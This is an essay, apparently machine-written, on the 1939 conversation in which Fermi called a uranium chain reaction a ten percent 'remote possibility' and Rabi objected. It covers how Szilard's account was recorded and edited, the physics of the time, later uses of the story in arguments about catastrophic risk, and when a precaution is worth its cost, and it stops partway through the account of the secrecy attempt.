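# Fermi, Rabi and "ten percent is not a remote possibility": acting on a chance of catastrophe

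## The conversation at Columbia in 1939 and how it was recorded

Around the end of January 1939, three physicists met in an office at Columbia University in New York and disagreed about whether to keep some uranium research secret. Enrico Fermi called the danger a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if they might die of it. The third physicist, Leo Szilard, recorded the story on tape some twenty years later, and almost everything known about the conversation comes from that tape. Writers on catastrophic risk often quote the exchange, lately in arguments about artificial intelligence.

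All three men had reason to think about Germany. Szilard was a Hungarian Jew who had lived in Berlin until 1933 and had kept two packed suitcases in his room during his last weeks there. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that by early 1939 he had neither a job nor a home. Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize, had left Italy because the Fascist race laws threatened his Jewish wife, and he had been in New York only a few weeks. Rabi was a professor of physics at Columbia and was on good enough terms with both men to carry messages between them.

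### Fission and the neutrons nobody had seen

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium turned into much lighter elements when it was struck by neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy for one atom, but far too little to notice. A power station or a bomb therefore needs a way to split an enormous number of nuclei.

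Neutrons can do that, if fission supplies them. Suppose each splitting nucleus releases a few neutrons, called secondary neutrons. Some escape from the metal, other atoms absorb some, and the rest split more uranium nuclei. Whether the process continues depends on the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, which physicists write as *k*. If *k* is 0.9, a hundred fissions lead to ninety, then to eighty-one, and the process stops after about a thousand in all. If *k* is exactly 1, fission continues at a steady rate. If *k* is 2, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and in theory about eighty doublings would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. A chain reaction is a process in which *k* is at least 1.

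The discovery of fission did not settle whether a chain reaction was possible, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) points out in its online exhibit. Physicists still had to find out whether fission released secondary neutrons and, if so, how many. In January 1939 nobody had yet detected one from uranium. In a talk that *Physics Today* printed in 1955, after his death, Fermi recalled that a slightly higher or lower probability could have made a chain reaction possible or impossible.

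Szilard had been looking for this reaction for more than five years. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row in London in the autumn of 1933 when he realized that an element that emitted two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, if enough of it were in one place. He applied for a patent and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he could not find such an element. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton, told him about Hahn's discovery, and on 26 January he cabled London to reverse the withdrawal. In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, Herbert Anderson, who worked with both men at Columbia, credits Szilard with inventing the chain reaction and Fermi with building it eight years later.

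Szilard worried about who else read the physics journals. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, German physicists were as able as any to take the next step, and the Munich crisis of September 1938 had convinced him that war was coming. He wrote at once that fission might lead to new sources of energy and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs" (quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government profile). In 1935 he had already proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only among themselves.

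### "Nuts!"

Szilard meant to speak to Fermi straight away, but he caught a cold in Princeton and spent the next week or ten days in bed with a fever. Meanwhile, Fermi independently had the same thought, that fission might release neutrons. He raised it with Niels Bohr at a physicists' conference in Washington that opened on 26 January, according to *Bohr's Trip to America*, a short history on the Atomic Archive website. When Szilard recovered, he went to see Rabi, who told him that Fermi had been talking about these things in Washington.

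Fermi was out, so Szilard left a message with Rabi. He said that fission very likely emits neutrons, that these may make a chain reaction possible, and that a chain reaction may lead to bombs, so the physicists ought to keep this to themselves.

The typescript of the tape, Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940*, recounts the rest. A few days later Szilard asked Rabi what Fermi had said, and Rabi told him Fermi had said "Nuts!" Szilard asked why. Rabi did not know, but Fermi was in, so they went to his office and Rabi asked him. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility that neutrons may be emitted in the fission of uranium", and added, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made." When Rabi asked what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said, "Well, ten per cent."

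"Ten per cent is not a remote possibility," Rabi replied, "if it means that we may die of it." He compared it to having pneumonia and being told by his doctor that there was a remote possibility of death, meaning ten percent. "I get excited about it," he said.

Fermi and Szilard were arguing about whether to withhold papers, a point that retellings easily lose. Nobody in the room had proposed stopping the research or building a bomb. Szilard was as eager as anyone to see the experiment done, and Fermi was already doing it. Anderson remembered that when Fermi returned to Columbia, he took Anderson into the office and wrote on the blackboard all the experiments they ought to do, the most important being to check that neutrons came out. Szilard wanted to hold back papers as a precaution, although this would go against scientific custom and weaken the authors' claim to be first. Fermi answered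 a request for secrecy with "Nuts!", and he gave the ten percent as his reason for not bothering with the precaution. Szilard went on to say on the tape that both of them had wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

Szilard did not date the conversation, but he placed it after Fermi's return from Washington, so after 26 January, and before the letter he says he wrote next, to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot. That letter survives in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard and is dated 2 February 1939. Given the "few days" between Szilard's two calls on Rabi, the meeting falls in the last days of January or the first two of February. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, began more than three years later.

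### From the tape to the books

Szilard planned a memoir but never wrote it. In 1960 he spent most of a year in hospital, with a tape recorder in his room for an oral history, but he used it to dictate a book of stories about the future. He also enjoyed talking to visitors who asked about the past, and his wife, Gertrud Weiss Szilard, recorded a few of these conversations. A note in the published text dates the recorded talk to 1960.

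Whoever typed up the recordings did so very literally. In *England 1933*, the typescript covering the years before he moved to America, Szilard breaks off to say "ja" while he tries to remember a date, and says that everybody got a job in England "except I". After his death, his widow and Kathleen Winsor edited the tapes for print, and the *Reminiscences* appeared in the yearbook *Perspectives in American History* in 1968. They wrote that they had changed only what was needed to turn spoken English into written English. This is nearly true, but they also removed the name of a friend who had lent Szilard $2,000 for the neutron experiment, because the friend had asked to stay anonymous. In the conversation with Fermi, they changed a few words of narration and nothing that Fermi or Rabi says. The book *The Intellectual Migration* reprinted the same text in 1969.

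Weart and Weiss Szilard edited a fuller edition, *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*, published in 1978. Unlike the earlier text, it runs together passages from several sources, with a bracketed number after each. The historian Bernard Bailyn had suggested something close to this in June 1969, when he advised Szilard's widow to work fragments of the unfinished memoir into the taped reminiscences. Many later readers, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, met the story through Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) copies the passage from Rhodes, and the copy differs from the earlier texts in several small places.

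| Version | How Szilard puts his question to Rabi | Fermi on the chain reaction | The doctor's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typescript of the tape | "I said to Rabi" | "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made" | "and that it's ten per cent" |
| *Reminiscences*, 1968 and 1969 | "asked" | "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made" | "and that it's 10 per cent" |
| Rhodes, as Yudkowsky quotes him | "I said to him" | "and then of course perhaps a chain reaction can be made" | "and it's ten percent" |

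Only the difference between "that" and "perhaps" matters. With "that", the remote possibility Fermi put at ten percent is that both neutrons are emitted and a chain reaction can be made. With "perhaps", readers would naturally take the ten percent as the chance of neutrons alone. The chain reaction would then be a further uncertainty, so Fermi would have thought it less likely than ten percent, possibly much less. The older wording is better supported, since it appears in the typescript and both early printings.

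It is still unclear how "perhaps" got in. A slip by Rhodes or Yudkowsky could explain that one word, but it explains the whole pattern less well, because Rhodes's version in the first column keeps the typescript's "I said", which the 1968 editors had dropped. It looks more as if somebody went back to the tape or the typescript and edited it afresh. The 1978 volume is the obvious candidate, but Rhodes had also been through the Szilard papers in La Jolla, California, as he mentioned in a June 1983 interview with the physicist Emilio Segrè (Rhodes 1983).

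### One witness

All these versions go back to Szilard's recollection of a conversation two decades old. Fermi had died in 1954 and could not correct him. Weart had the physicists' papers and a set of oral history interviews when he reconstructed the affair in 1976, but his source for "Nuts!" was still Szilard. Rabi lived until 1988, by which time the story had been printed several times, but no account by him has turned up to confirm or contradict it.

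Szilard did not always include Rabi's retort when he described these months. The folder that holds the typescript also holds a short sketch he wrote about them for the memoir he had outlined in 1960. The sketch describes his wish for secrecy and its collapse but leaves out the retort. It covers almost three years in four pages, so the omission is weak evidence against the story.

Szilard's letter to Joliot is the closest thing to a check on the story from 1939, and it supports the setting well. Szilard wrote that "in the last few days" physicists in America had been discussing whether to prevent publication, that they had reached no definite conclusion, and that Fermi was in charge of the experiments at Columbia. He did not mention Rabi or ten percent. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, about fission among other things, but according to Weart he did not mention secrecy, which is consistent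 with his thinking the idea was nuts.

On the tape, Szilard said he had told Joliot that his personal view was that nothing should be published if neutrons appeared. His letter to Joliot was much milder. In it he reported the discussion, called the letter a precaution that he hoped was unnecessary, and invited Joliot's opinion. He remembered the date, recipient and subject correctly, but he remembered himself as firmer than he had been, so he may have sharpened Fermi's and Rabi's parts in the conversation as well.

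The vocabulary, at least, was in use at the time. On 31 March 1939 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist who was working with Szilard on the secrecy plan, cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett to ask for help. He explained that the Columbia physicists had agreed to delay their papers because of a "remote but not negligible chance" of grave misuse in Europe. This is very nearly Rabi's distinction, written two months after the conversation. It makes the exchange easier to believe, though it also shows that Szilard's own circle used the word "remote". Szilard himself had opened his letter to Joliot with the "remote possibility" that he might have to send a cable.

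It is well established that a conversation about secrecy took place and that Fermi opposed secrecy, but Szilard is the only source for the figure of ten percent and for Rabi's answer.

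## Where Fermi's ten percent came from and whether it was a bad estimate

If Szilard remembered the figure correctly, Fermi gave his ten percent estimate about six weeks after the discovery of fission and a month before anyone at Columbia detected neutrons from splitting uranium. He was guessing at the result of an experiment he was about to do. There was a good argument that the neutrons would appear, and a weaker one that there would be too few of them for a chain reaction.

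### The physics in January 1939

The good argument came from counting neutrons. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. Uranium-238, the common form of uranium, has 92 protons and 146 neutrons. Hahn and Strassmann had found barium, which has 56 protons, so the other fragment had to be krypton, which has 36. Ordinary barium and krypton nuclei have about 130 neutrons between them, so the two fragments of a uranium nucleus have about fifteen too many, and a few of these might well fly off.

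Szilard recalled thinking that the fragments "must emit neutrons" as soon as Wigner told him the news, in an account reprinted in *The Intellectual Migration*. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, according to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) in *Nuclear Fission*. Within minutes of seeing the evidence on an oscilloscope, he suggested that fission should also release neutrons.

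Fermi had made the argument himself when he and Bohr spoke about fission in Washington on 26 January. Anderson writes that Fermi mentioned that neutrons might come out, since the fragments would have a large neutron excess. Anderson calls this "only a guess", but physicists at the meeting rushed to call their laboratories. Fermi's own account, in a January 1954 talk reproduced in Columbia University's *Fermi at Columbia*, is less dramatic. He said that the meeting had discussed fission as a source of power in "semi-jocular earnest". Within about a week, then, Fermi both told a conference why neutrons might be expected and, in his office, called them a remote possibility.

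The argument had a gap, because a nucleus with too many neutrons can also turn one into a proton and emit an electron. This process, beta decay, releases no neutrons. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, and beta decay corrects the rest of the imbalance, but in January 1939 nobody knew whether the number was five, two or zero. As Anderson put it, nothing known then "guaranteed" any neutrons at all.

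The weaker argument started from the fact that uranium lies about in the ground without exploding. Otto Frisch, who had worked out with Lise Meitner what Hahn's result meant, did not think of a chain reaction until a colleague in Copenhagen suggested it. He then decided that the existence of uranium deposits ruled it out, Badash and colleagues report. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had reasoned in the same way in 1922, when he told a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet." (It had. In 1972 French scientists found the remains of natural chain reactions, about two billion years old, in a uranium deposit in Gabon.)

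This reasoning counts against a chain reaction in uranium ore, where the metal is thinly spread through rock that absorbs neutrons. It has little bearing on uranium purified and arranged to produce one, and none on whether fission releases neutrons.

Neutrons alone would not have been enough. For a chain reaction *k*, the number of new fissions per fission, has to reach 1, and it is the product of two quantities:

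*k* = (secondary neutrons per fission) × (share of them that split another nucleus)

Some neutrons escape, impurities absorb others, and uranium absorbs many without splitting. The more neutrons each fission releases, the more the chain reaction can lose and still continue.

| Neutrons per fission | Share that must cause another fission | Share that can go to waste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none |
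| 2 (Columbia's estimate, March 1939) | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 (the true value, roughly) | 40% | 60% |
| 3.5 (the Paris estimate, April 1939) | 29% | 71% |

Weart writes that with about two neutrons per fission, a chain reaction looked only barely possible. The second factor was just as uncertain. In the spring of 1939 Anderson, Fermi and Szilard put uranium in water, which slows neutrons and so makes them better at splitting uranium. They measured more neutrons coming out of the uranium than going into it and thought they had shown that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. Then a visiting physicist, George Placzek, told them they were wrong because the water was absorbing too many neutrons, and with less water the uranium would absorb more. By then the leading experts had known for months that fission released neutrons, but they still did not know whether a chain reaction would work.

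### Ten percent of what?

In the oldest wording of the story, Fermi's "remote possibility" covers both the release of neutrons and the chain reaction. People who repeat the story sometimes apply the ten percent to the neutrons alone, and sometimes to the bomb. The estimate looks quite different in each case.

Ten percent was too low an estimate of the chance that fission releases any neutrons. Fermi knew the argument from neutron excess well enough to present it at a conference, and the evidence from uranium deposits did not weaken it.

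According to Badash and colleagues, British physicists gave a power source an even chance a few months later, in late April, after the Paris result had reached London, and thought a bomb far less likely. If Fermi would also have given a chain reaction an even chance once he knew there were neutrons, his ten percent implies that he gave the neutrons only one chance in five, which again seems low. But the British were relying on the figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high, and Weart reports that Fermi doubted whether there would be *enough* neutrons. A physicist could reasonably have put the chance of neutrons at 60 percent and the chance that there would be enough of them at one in six. That also gives ten percent, so the estimate was pessimistic but not foolish.

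Fermi treated the question as open. On 24 February, before anyone at Columbia had seen the neutrons, a news release quoted him as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present.

Szilard was worried about a bomb, and Rabi's talk of dying only makes sense if he had one in mind too. But a bomb required several more steps. Uranium-235, the rare form that slow neutrons split, makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and in April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that it was preposterous to expect to separate enough of it. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. The United States later spent two billion dollars on the attempt. If Fermi meant the chance of a bomb in time for the coming war, ten percent was a reasonable estimate in January 1939, and perhaps even generous.

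### Did he make it up?

Yudkowsky does not think Fermi had a good reason for saying ten percent. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* he argues that chain reactions were "the default projection from what was already known". Anyone who said they were impossible was predicting some new physical fact, and no such fact existed. The absence of a chain reaction by January 1939 was also little evidence against them, since nobody would have produced one by then even if they were possible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the sceptical senior scientist, and guesses that Fermi would have said "one percent" if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

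Edward Teller, another of the Hungarian physicists in Szilard's circle, recalled Fermi using ten percent in a different conversation. *Where Is Everybody?* (Eric Jones, 1985) collects accounts of a lunch at Los Alamos in about 1950 at which Fermi asked why nobody had seen any extraterrestrials. Teller wrote to Jones that on the walk to lunch Fermi had asked how probable it was that within ten years there would be clear evidence of an object moving faster than light. Teller said one in a million. Fermi told him this was much too low and that the probability was more like ten percent, which Teller called "the well known figure for a Fermi miracle".

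If Teller was right, Fermi habitually said ten percent for something that would astonish him but that he would not rule out, so he probably did not calculate anything in front of Rabi. But the evidence is thin, because Teller was writing more than thirty years afterwards, and Emil Konopinski, who was also on the walk, remembered only that the numbers "changed rapidly" as Fermi and Teller argued. The anecdote also counts against the motive Yudkowsky suggests, because on that walk Teller was the sceptic and Fermi used ten percent to argue for a higher probability.

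Commenters pointed out to Yudkowsky that when Fermi gave his estimate, nobody had seen fission release a neutron, so the claim that a chain reaction would work depended on new facts just as much as the claim that it wouldn't. They seem to be right. The known laws of physics did not determine how many neutrons fission releases, so somebody had to measure it. Yudkowsky's "default projection" fits the neutrons much better than it fits the chain reaction.

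They also argued that uranium came close to being unusable for a chain reaction. Many nuclei split when a fast neutron hits them, but most of these, including uranium-238, cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only fast neutrons split uranium-238, and most of the neutrons from its own fission slow down before they can do so. Uranium-235 is the only usable material that occurs in nature in any quantity. Half of it decays every 700 million years, and the Earth is more than six times that old, so only about one percent of the original stock is left. Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, would not have avoided the problem, because making it in bulk takes a reactor, and the first reactors ran on the uranium-235 in natural uranium. One commenter objected that other materials can also sustain a chain reaction, but people have to manufacture those.

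This persuaded Yudkowsky to publish a correction, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He wrote that the first reactor had effectively been "empty space with a scattering of U235 dust". If every route to nuclear weapons depended on that sparse U235, weapons were almost impossible, and Fermi's ten percent "may have actually been justifiable". He still could not see why the estimate should be ten percent rather than two or fifty.

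The correction changes the question from chain reactions, the subject of the first post, to weapons. It also relies on the scarcity of uranium-235, which cannot have been Fermi's reason for doubt in January, because Bohr did not suggest until February 1939 that this was the form that slow neutrons split. The correction does show how much had to go right. Someone who knew none of these details could still have suspected that there were many ways for a chain reaction to fail, and could have lowered his estimate for that reason.

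### Fermi as a failed forecaster

Several writers have since used the story as an example of an expert getting the future wrong. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that three years before the first reactor, Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That figure follows if Fermi's ten percent was the chance of a chain reaction, but it makes him sound much surer than he does in Szilard's account. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility" and was overseeing one four years later. A footnote adds the ten percent and Rabi's reply. According to *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Michael Aird, 2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same case to make a similar point.

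Aird agrees with Ord that people should not bet their lives on an expert's confident dismissal, but he doubts that this case shows it. If Fermi really meant ten percent, he may have been well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the things he called ten percent likely happened, and this could have been one of them. Checking this would require a larger set of Fermi's forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

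Aird's other objection is to how the examples were chosen. Ord and Yudkowsky draw on a handful of famous cases, including Rutherford on atomic energy and the Wright brothers on flight. Aird argues that someone looking for mistaken experts could find four good examples almost as easily if experts were right 99 percent of the time as if they were right 1 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that Fermi, two years before he built the first reactor, had said nuclear energy was fifty years away. Yudkowsky noted that he was giving the date from memory. He repeated the claim in the 2017 essay, adding that he had "neglected to keep the citation". A source is hard to find, and the remark does not sound like the Fermi whom Anderson remembered. When other physicists at Columbia turned to separating uranium-235, Fermi told Anderson to stay with him and work on natural uranium. "We'll be the first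 to make the chain reaction," he said. Wilbur Wright did say something similar. In a 1908 speech that Aird quotes from Ord, Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky also uses that story, and he may have confused the two, since both the fifty years and the two years match. Until a source appears, the claim should not count against Fermi.

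Some of Aird's readers were not convinced. One replied that every fact he had checked was accurate, and that he had no evidence that the Fermi story meant anything other than what Ord and Yudkowsky took it to mean. Another argued that a good forecast is little better than a bad one if the forecaster words it in a way that misleads listeners. If every expert who privately believes in a ten percent chance calls it "remote", nobody can learn of a danger by listening to experts. The same reader called the exact number a distraction. Less than four years before he ran a reactor, Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed, and this lack of information is why new technology is hard to predict.

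The complaint about wording is strong. Most people would take "remote" to mean much less than ten percent, and Rabi found out what Fermi meant only because he asked for a number. The red herring argument shows that the question was hard, which Aird had not denied, but not that Fermi answered it badly. Someone who knows he is missing information can fairly give a low but far from negligible number.

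A small calculation shows how much one event can say about a forecaster. Suppose you start out fairly confident in Fermi, and give odds of 10 to 1 that the events he calls ten percent likely happen 10 percent of the time and not 50 percent of the time. Then one of those events happens. It was five times as likely to happen if the true rate is 50 percent, so you divide the odds by five:

(10 / 1) × (0.10 / 0.50) = 2 / 1

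Your confidence that Fermi was well calibrated falls from 91 percent to 67 percent. As Aird says, one event can't show that he was badly calibrated, but it should worry you. If a second event he had given a 10 percent chance also happened, the odds would be 5:2 that he was badly calibrated. In Teller's story, Fermi also gave a 10 percent chance that something would be found moving faster than light, and nobody found such a thing in the 1950s. That outcome is 1.8 times as likely if such events happen 10 percent of the time as if they happen 50 percent of the time, so it raises the odds that he was well calibrated from 2:1 to 3.6:1.

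However, the calculation is valid only if somebody chose the forecast without knowing how it turned out, and nobody did. If uranium had released no neutrons, Szilard would have had little reason to tell the story in 1960, and Ord and Yudkowsky would have had no reason to repeat it. Readers hear about this forecast only because the chain reaction worked, and that would be the case whether Fermi's true rate was 10 percent or 50 percent. The odds should therefore stay close to 10 to 1, and what physicists knew in January 1939 is a better test of his estimate than the reactor he built in 1942.

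## Why ten percent can be enough to act on, and what the physicists did

In Fermi's office, Rabi first got a number, ten percent, for "a remote possibility," and then treated it as a reason to act. He cannot have thought that number settled the argument over secrecy, because about two months later, by Szilard's account, he wanted Szilard to give way.

### How remote is "remote"?

Rabi's claim that ten percent is not a remote possibility fits the official terms that American and British intelligence analysts use today. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, divides probabilities into seven ranges and sets the words analysts must use for each. "Remote" means 1 to 5 percent. Ten percent falls in the next range, 5 to 20 percent, which analysts must call "very unlikely" or "highly improbable". The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty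 in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) is almost the same. It uses "remote chance" for anything up to about 5 percent and puts ten percent at the bottom of the "highly unlikely" range.

Fermi had no such scale in 1939, and people use these words loosely when nobody defines them. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand descriptions of medical risk. On average, people took "rare" to mean about 10 percent, with averages in individual studies from 7 to 21 percent. European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for risks between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. "Rare" does not mean quite the same as "remote", but Fermi's use of "remote" for ten percent looks ordinary compared with those answers.

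Rabi said that ten percent is not remote *if* we may die of it, which is slightly odd if taken literally, as though the same ten percent would be remote if it only meant a headache. But many people do read probability words this way, and one experiment comes close to Rabi's example of a doctor and a patient. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" go deaf soon, or "possibly" suffer from insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10 to 100 percent matched what the doctor believed. The best match averaged 67 percent for deafness and 59 percent for insomnia.

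The gap seems to arise because people think the doctor is softening bad news. Sixty percent of participants thought the doctor said "possibly" about deafness to break the news tactfully, and only 17 percent thought so about insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases gave almost the same answer for each, 56 and 57 percent. So a patient who hears "a remote possibility" may reasonably wonder whether the doctor is being kind, and a number leaves less room for that doubt.

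Severity also affects how forecasters describe likelihood. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, tested 363 weather forecasters and other weather professionals in Southeast Asia. They told each participant the numerical chance of some impact, such as flood damage, and asked for a warning on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. Participants could show how bad the impact was on the severity scale, but many still put severe impacts in a higher likelihood category than minor ones with the same numerical chance. In the main study, this effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, while a pilot had found it in the Philippines and not in Indonesia. When the researchers asked directly about raising the likelihood category for severe impacts, most participants rejected the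 practice.

Liefgreen and colleagues would ideally keep likelihood and severity apart, because people differ in how readily they should act on a warning, so exaggerating the likelihood helps some and harms others. They add that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability may be right to lean towards the less harmful mistake. Keeping likelihood and severity apart also makes Rabi's point clearer, because the possibility of death changes what you should do about a ten percent chance without changing the probability itself.

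### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Then you should act if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the action threshold, the probability above which the precaution pays: *C* / (*rL*).

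Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the precaution costs 5, in any unit you like.

| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Action threshold | Expected loss prevented if *p* is 10% | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 50 | Yes, easily |
| 0.05 | 10% | 5 | Breaks even |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1 | No |

A precaution that halves the risk of a catastrophe is worth taking at any probability above 1 percent, so ten percent is far more than enough. A precaution that removes only a hundredth of the risk of the same catastrophe is worth taking only if the probability is above 50 percent.

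Rabi's reply covers *p* and *L* but not *r* or *C*, so it isn't enough to decide whether to withhold a physics paper. In this example, how much of the risk a precaution removes matters more than whether Fermi's number was right. A precaution is worth four times as much if the true chance was 20 percent rather than 5 percent, but fifty times as much if it halves the risk rather than removing a hundredth of it.

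The formula leaves out timing, which mattered a great deal in 1939. A physicist can publish a withheld paper a month later but can't take back one that the Germans have read. A short delay to do the measurement therefore does little harm and keeps both choices open. The formula also covers precautions that backfire. If secrecy slows your own side more than the enemy, *r* is negative and no probability is high enough to justify secrecy.

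### Rabi's pneumonia patient

Rabi's comparison with pneumonia shows how much is at stake. Pneumonia was a familiar cause of death in 1939, before penicillin was available as a treatment, and nobody would have thought a patient foolish for worrying about a ten percent chance of dying from it.

The comparison is less useful for deciding what to do. A patient can use whatever treatment the hospital offers without anyone else's permission, and if it halves the risk of death, the patient belongs in the top row of the table. Szilard's precaution would work only if rival laboratories in several countries agreed to it, and one refusal could spoil it, so it might have belonged in any of the three rows.

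Fermi's ten percent was less reliable than a doctor's, because a doctor has seen or read about many earlier patients, whereas nobody had any earlier chain reactions to count. That is no reason to treat Fermi's figure as lower, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

Rabi said he would "get excited", not that the patient should accept any particular treatment. A patient who gets excited asks questions and wants tests. These take little effort, so even a small probability justifies them. For uranium, the equivalent was to find out quickly whether fission released neutrons, which Fermi was already planning to do. The list of his experiments in Anderson's notebook is dated 29 January, around the time Szilard was asking for secrecy.

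### Two ways of being conservative

Fermi understood how bad the loss could be. Weart mentions an account of Fermi roughly calculating the hole that a kilogram of uranium would leave in Manhattan if it exploded. But to Fermi, being conservative meant playing the possibility down, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst.

Both kinds of caution are sensible. Fermi's is about what to believe, and it stops scientists from announcing results they don't have. People use Szilard's when deciding what to do, such as how to build a dam. A physicist can use both, saying that a chain reaction will probably not work while still preparing for the chance that it will.

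Neither man separated the two. When Fermi answered "Nuts!", he went from "this probably won't happen" to "so we needn't do anything". That treats ten percent as zero, which would make no precaution worth any cost, even one that halved the risk. Szilard's rule treats ten percent as a hundred, which makes even a precaution that removes only a hundredth of the risk look worthwhile, because its benefit is 1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and its cost is 5. At the real figure of ten percent, only the first precaution is worth its cost, but Fermi's rule would exclude both and Szilard's would allow both.

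Szilard reasoned like this about graphite too. In the summer of 1939 he convinced himself that uranium and graphite would sustain a chain reaction. Anderson writes that Szilard had no hard evidence and argued that any other assumption would be too risky. He was right about graphite, but the risk of ignoring a possibility is a reason to prepare for it, not evidence that it is true. Szilard later said that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science, but that they disagreed from the start about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war" (quoted in Byers, 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*).

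### An afternoon's experiment

Szilard wanted to look for the neutrons, but he had no laboratory and no radium. He describes in *The Intellectual Migration* how he asked his wealthy friends for money, and they wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. He couldn't be sure until he had done it. Then he asked a less wealthy friend, an inventor who lived partly on royalties. The friend asked how much he needed and wrote a cheque for $2,000. Szilard rented a gram of radium, sent to Oxford for a block of beryllium he had used there, and got permission to work at Columbia for three months.

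Physicists had to fire neutrons at uranium to split it, which made the few new neutrons hard to detect among the many they had fired. Szilard's source avoided this problem by splitting the uranium with slow neutrons, which gamma rays from the radium knocked out of the beryllium. If fission released fast neutrons, a detector could pick them out by their higher energy. Walter Zinn, a physicist at Columbia, had already built a suitable detector. On 3 March he and Szilard switched it on and saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon.

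On another floor of the same building, Fermi and Anderson were doing a different experiment with a source of fast neutrons. Szilard pointed out to Fermi that a fast neutron might knock an extra neutron out of a nucleus without splitting it, so some of the neutrons they counted might not come from fission. Fermi didn't take this very seriously, but he agreed that a source of slower neutrons would leave less doubt. He borrowed Szilard's, repeated the experiment, and still found that uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed.

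By the middle of March, both groups knew that fission released neutrons, but they had only a rough idea of how many. Still, $2,000 and an afternoon had produced a great deal of information, and Fermi and Szilard had both wanted this precaution.

Fermi also agreed to warn the government. Soon after the experiments, Wigner told Fermi and Pegram, the head of the physics department, that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone. Fermi went to Washington to explain it to a US Navy committee. Szilard says Fermi did this "in his cautious way" and that nothing came of it. One of the Navy's advisers telephoned a physicist afterwards to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

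Fermi doubted for years that there would be a bomb, but he kept making measurements that a bomb project would later need. According to Byers, he did not believe in a bomb until 1941. The physicist Mark Oliphant visited him that spring and found that Fermi only wanted to know whether a reactor would work.

### The attempt at secrecy

Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February partly because of a misunderstanding. As he remembered it, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot in Paris, in which Halban described Joliot's experiments as secret. Szilard assumed that Joliot was looking for neutrons from fission. Weart found that the visitor to whom the telegram was addressed had left Paris before Joliot began work on fission, so it is unclear which experiments Halban meant. By the time Szilard wrote, though, Joliot was looking for these neutrons.

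The French did not answer. The letter told them to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and no cable came. Fermi wrote to Joliot that he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, which gave the French a reason to hurry. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris group, recalled that they thought the idea had been abandoned and "simply published."

On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, and a few days later Szilard and Teller met Fermi in Washington and urged him to withhold them. Fermi thought publication was a basic duty of science. After a long discussion he said this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority if it opposed publication. He offered to have Pegram ask for an indefinite delay. This was a large concession, because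 he had called the idea nuts.

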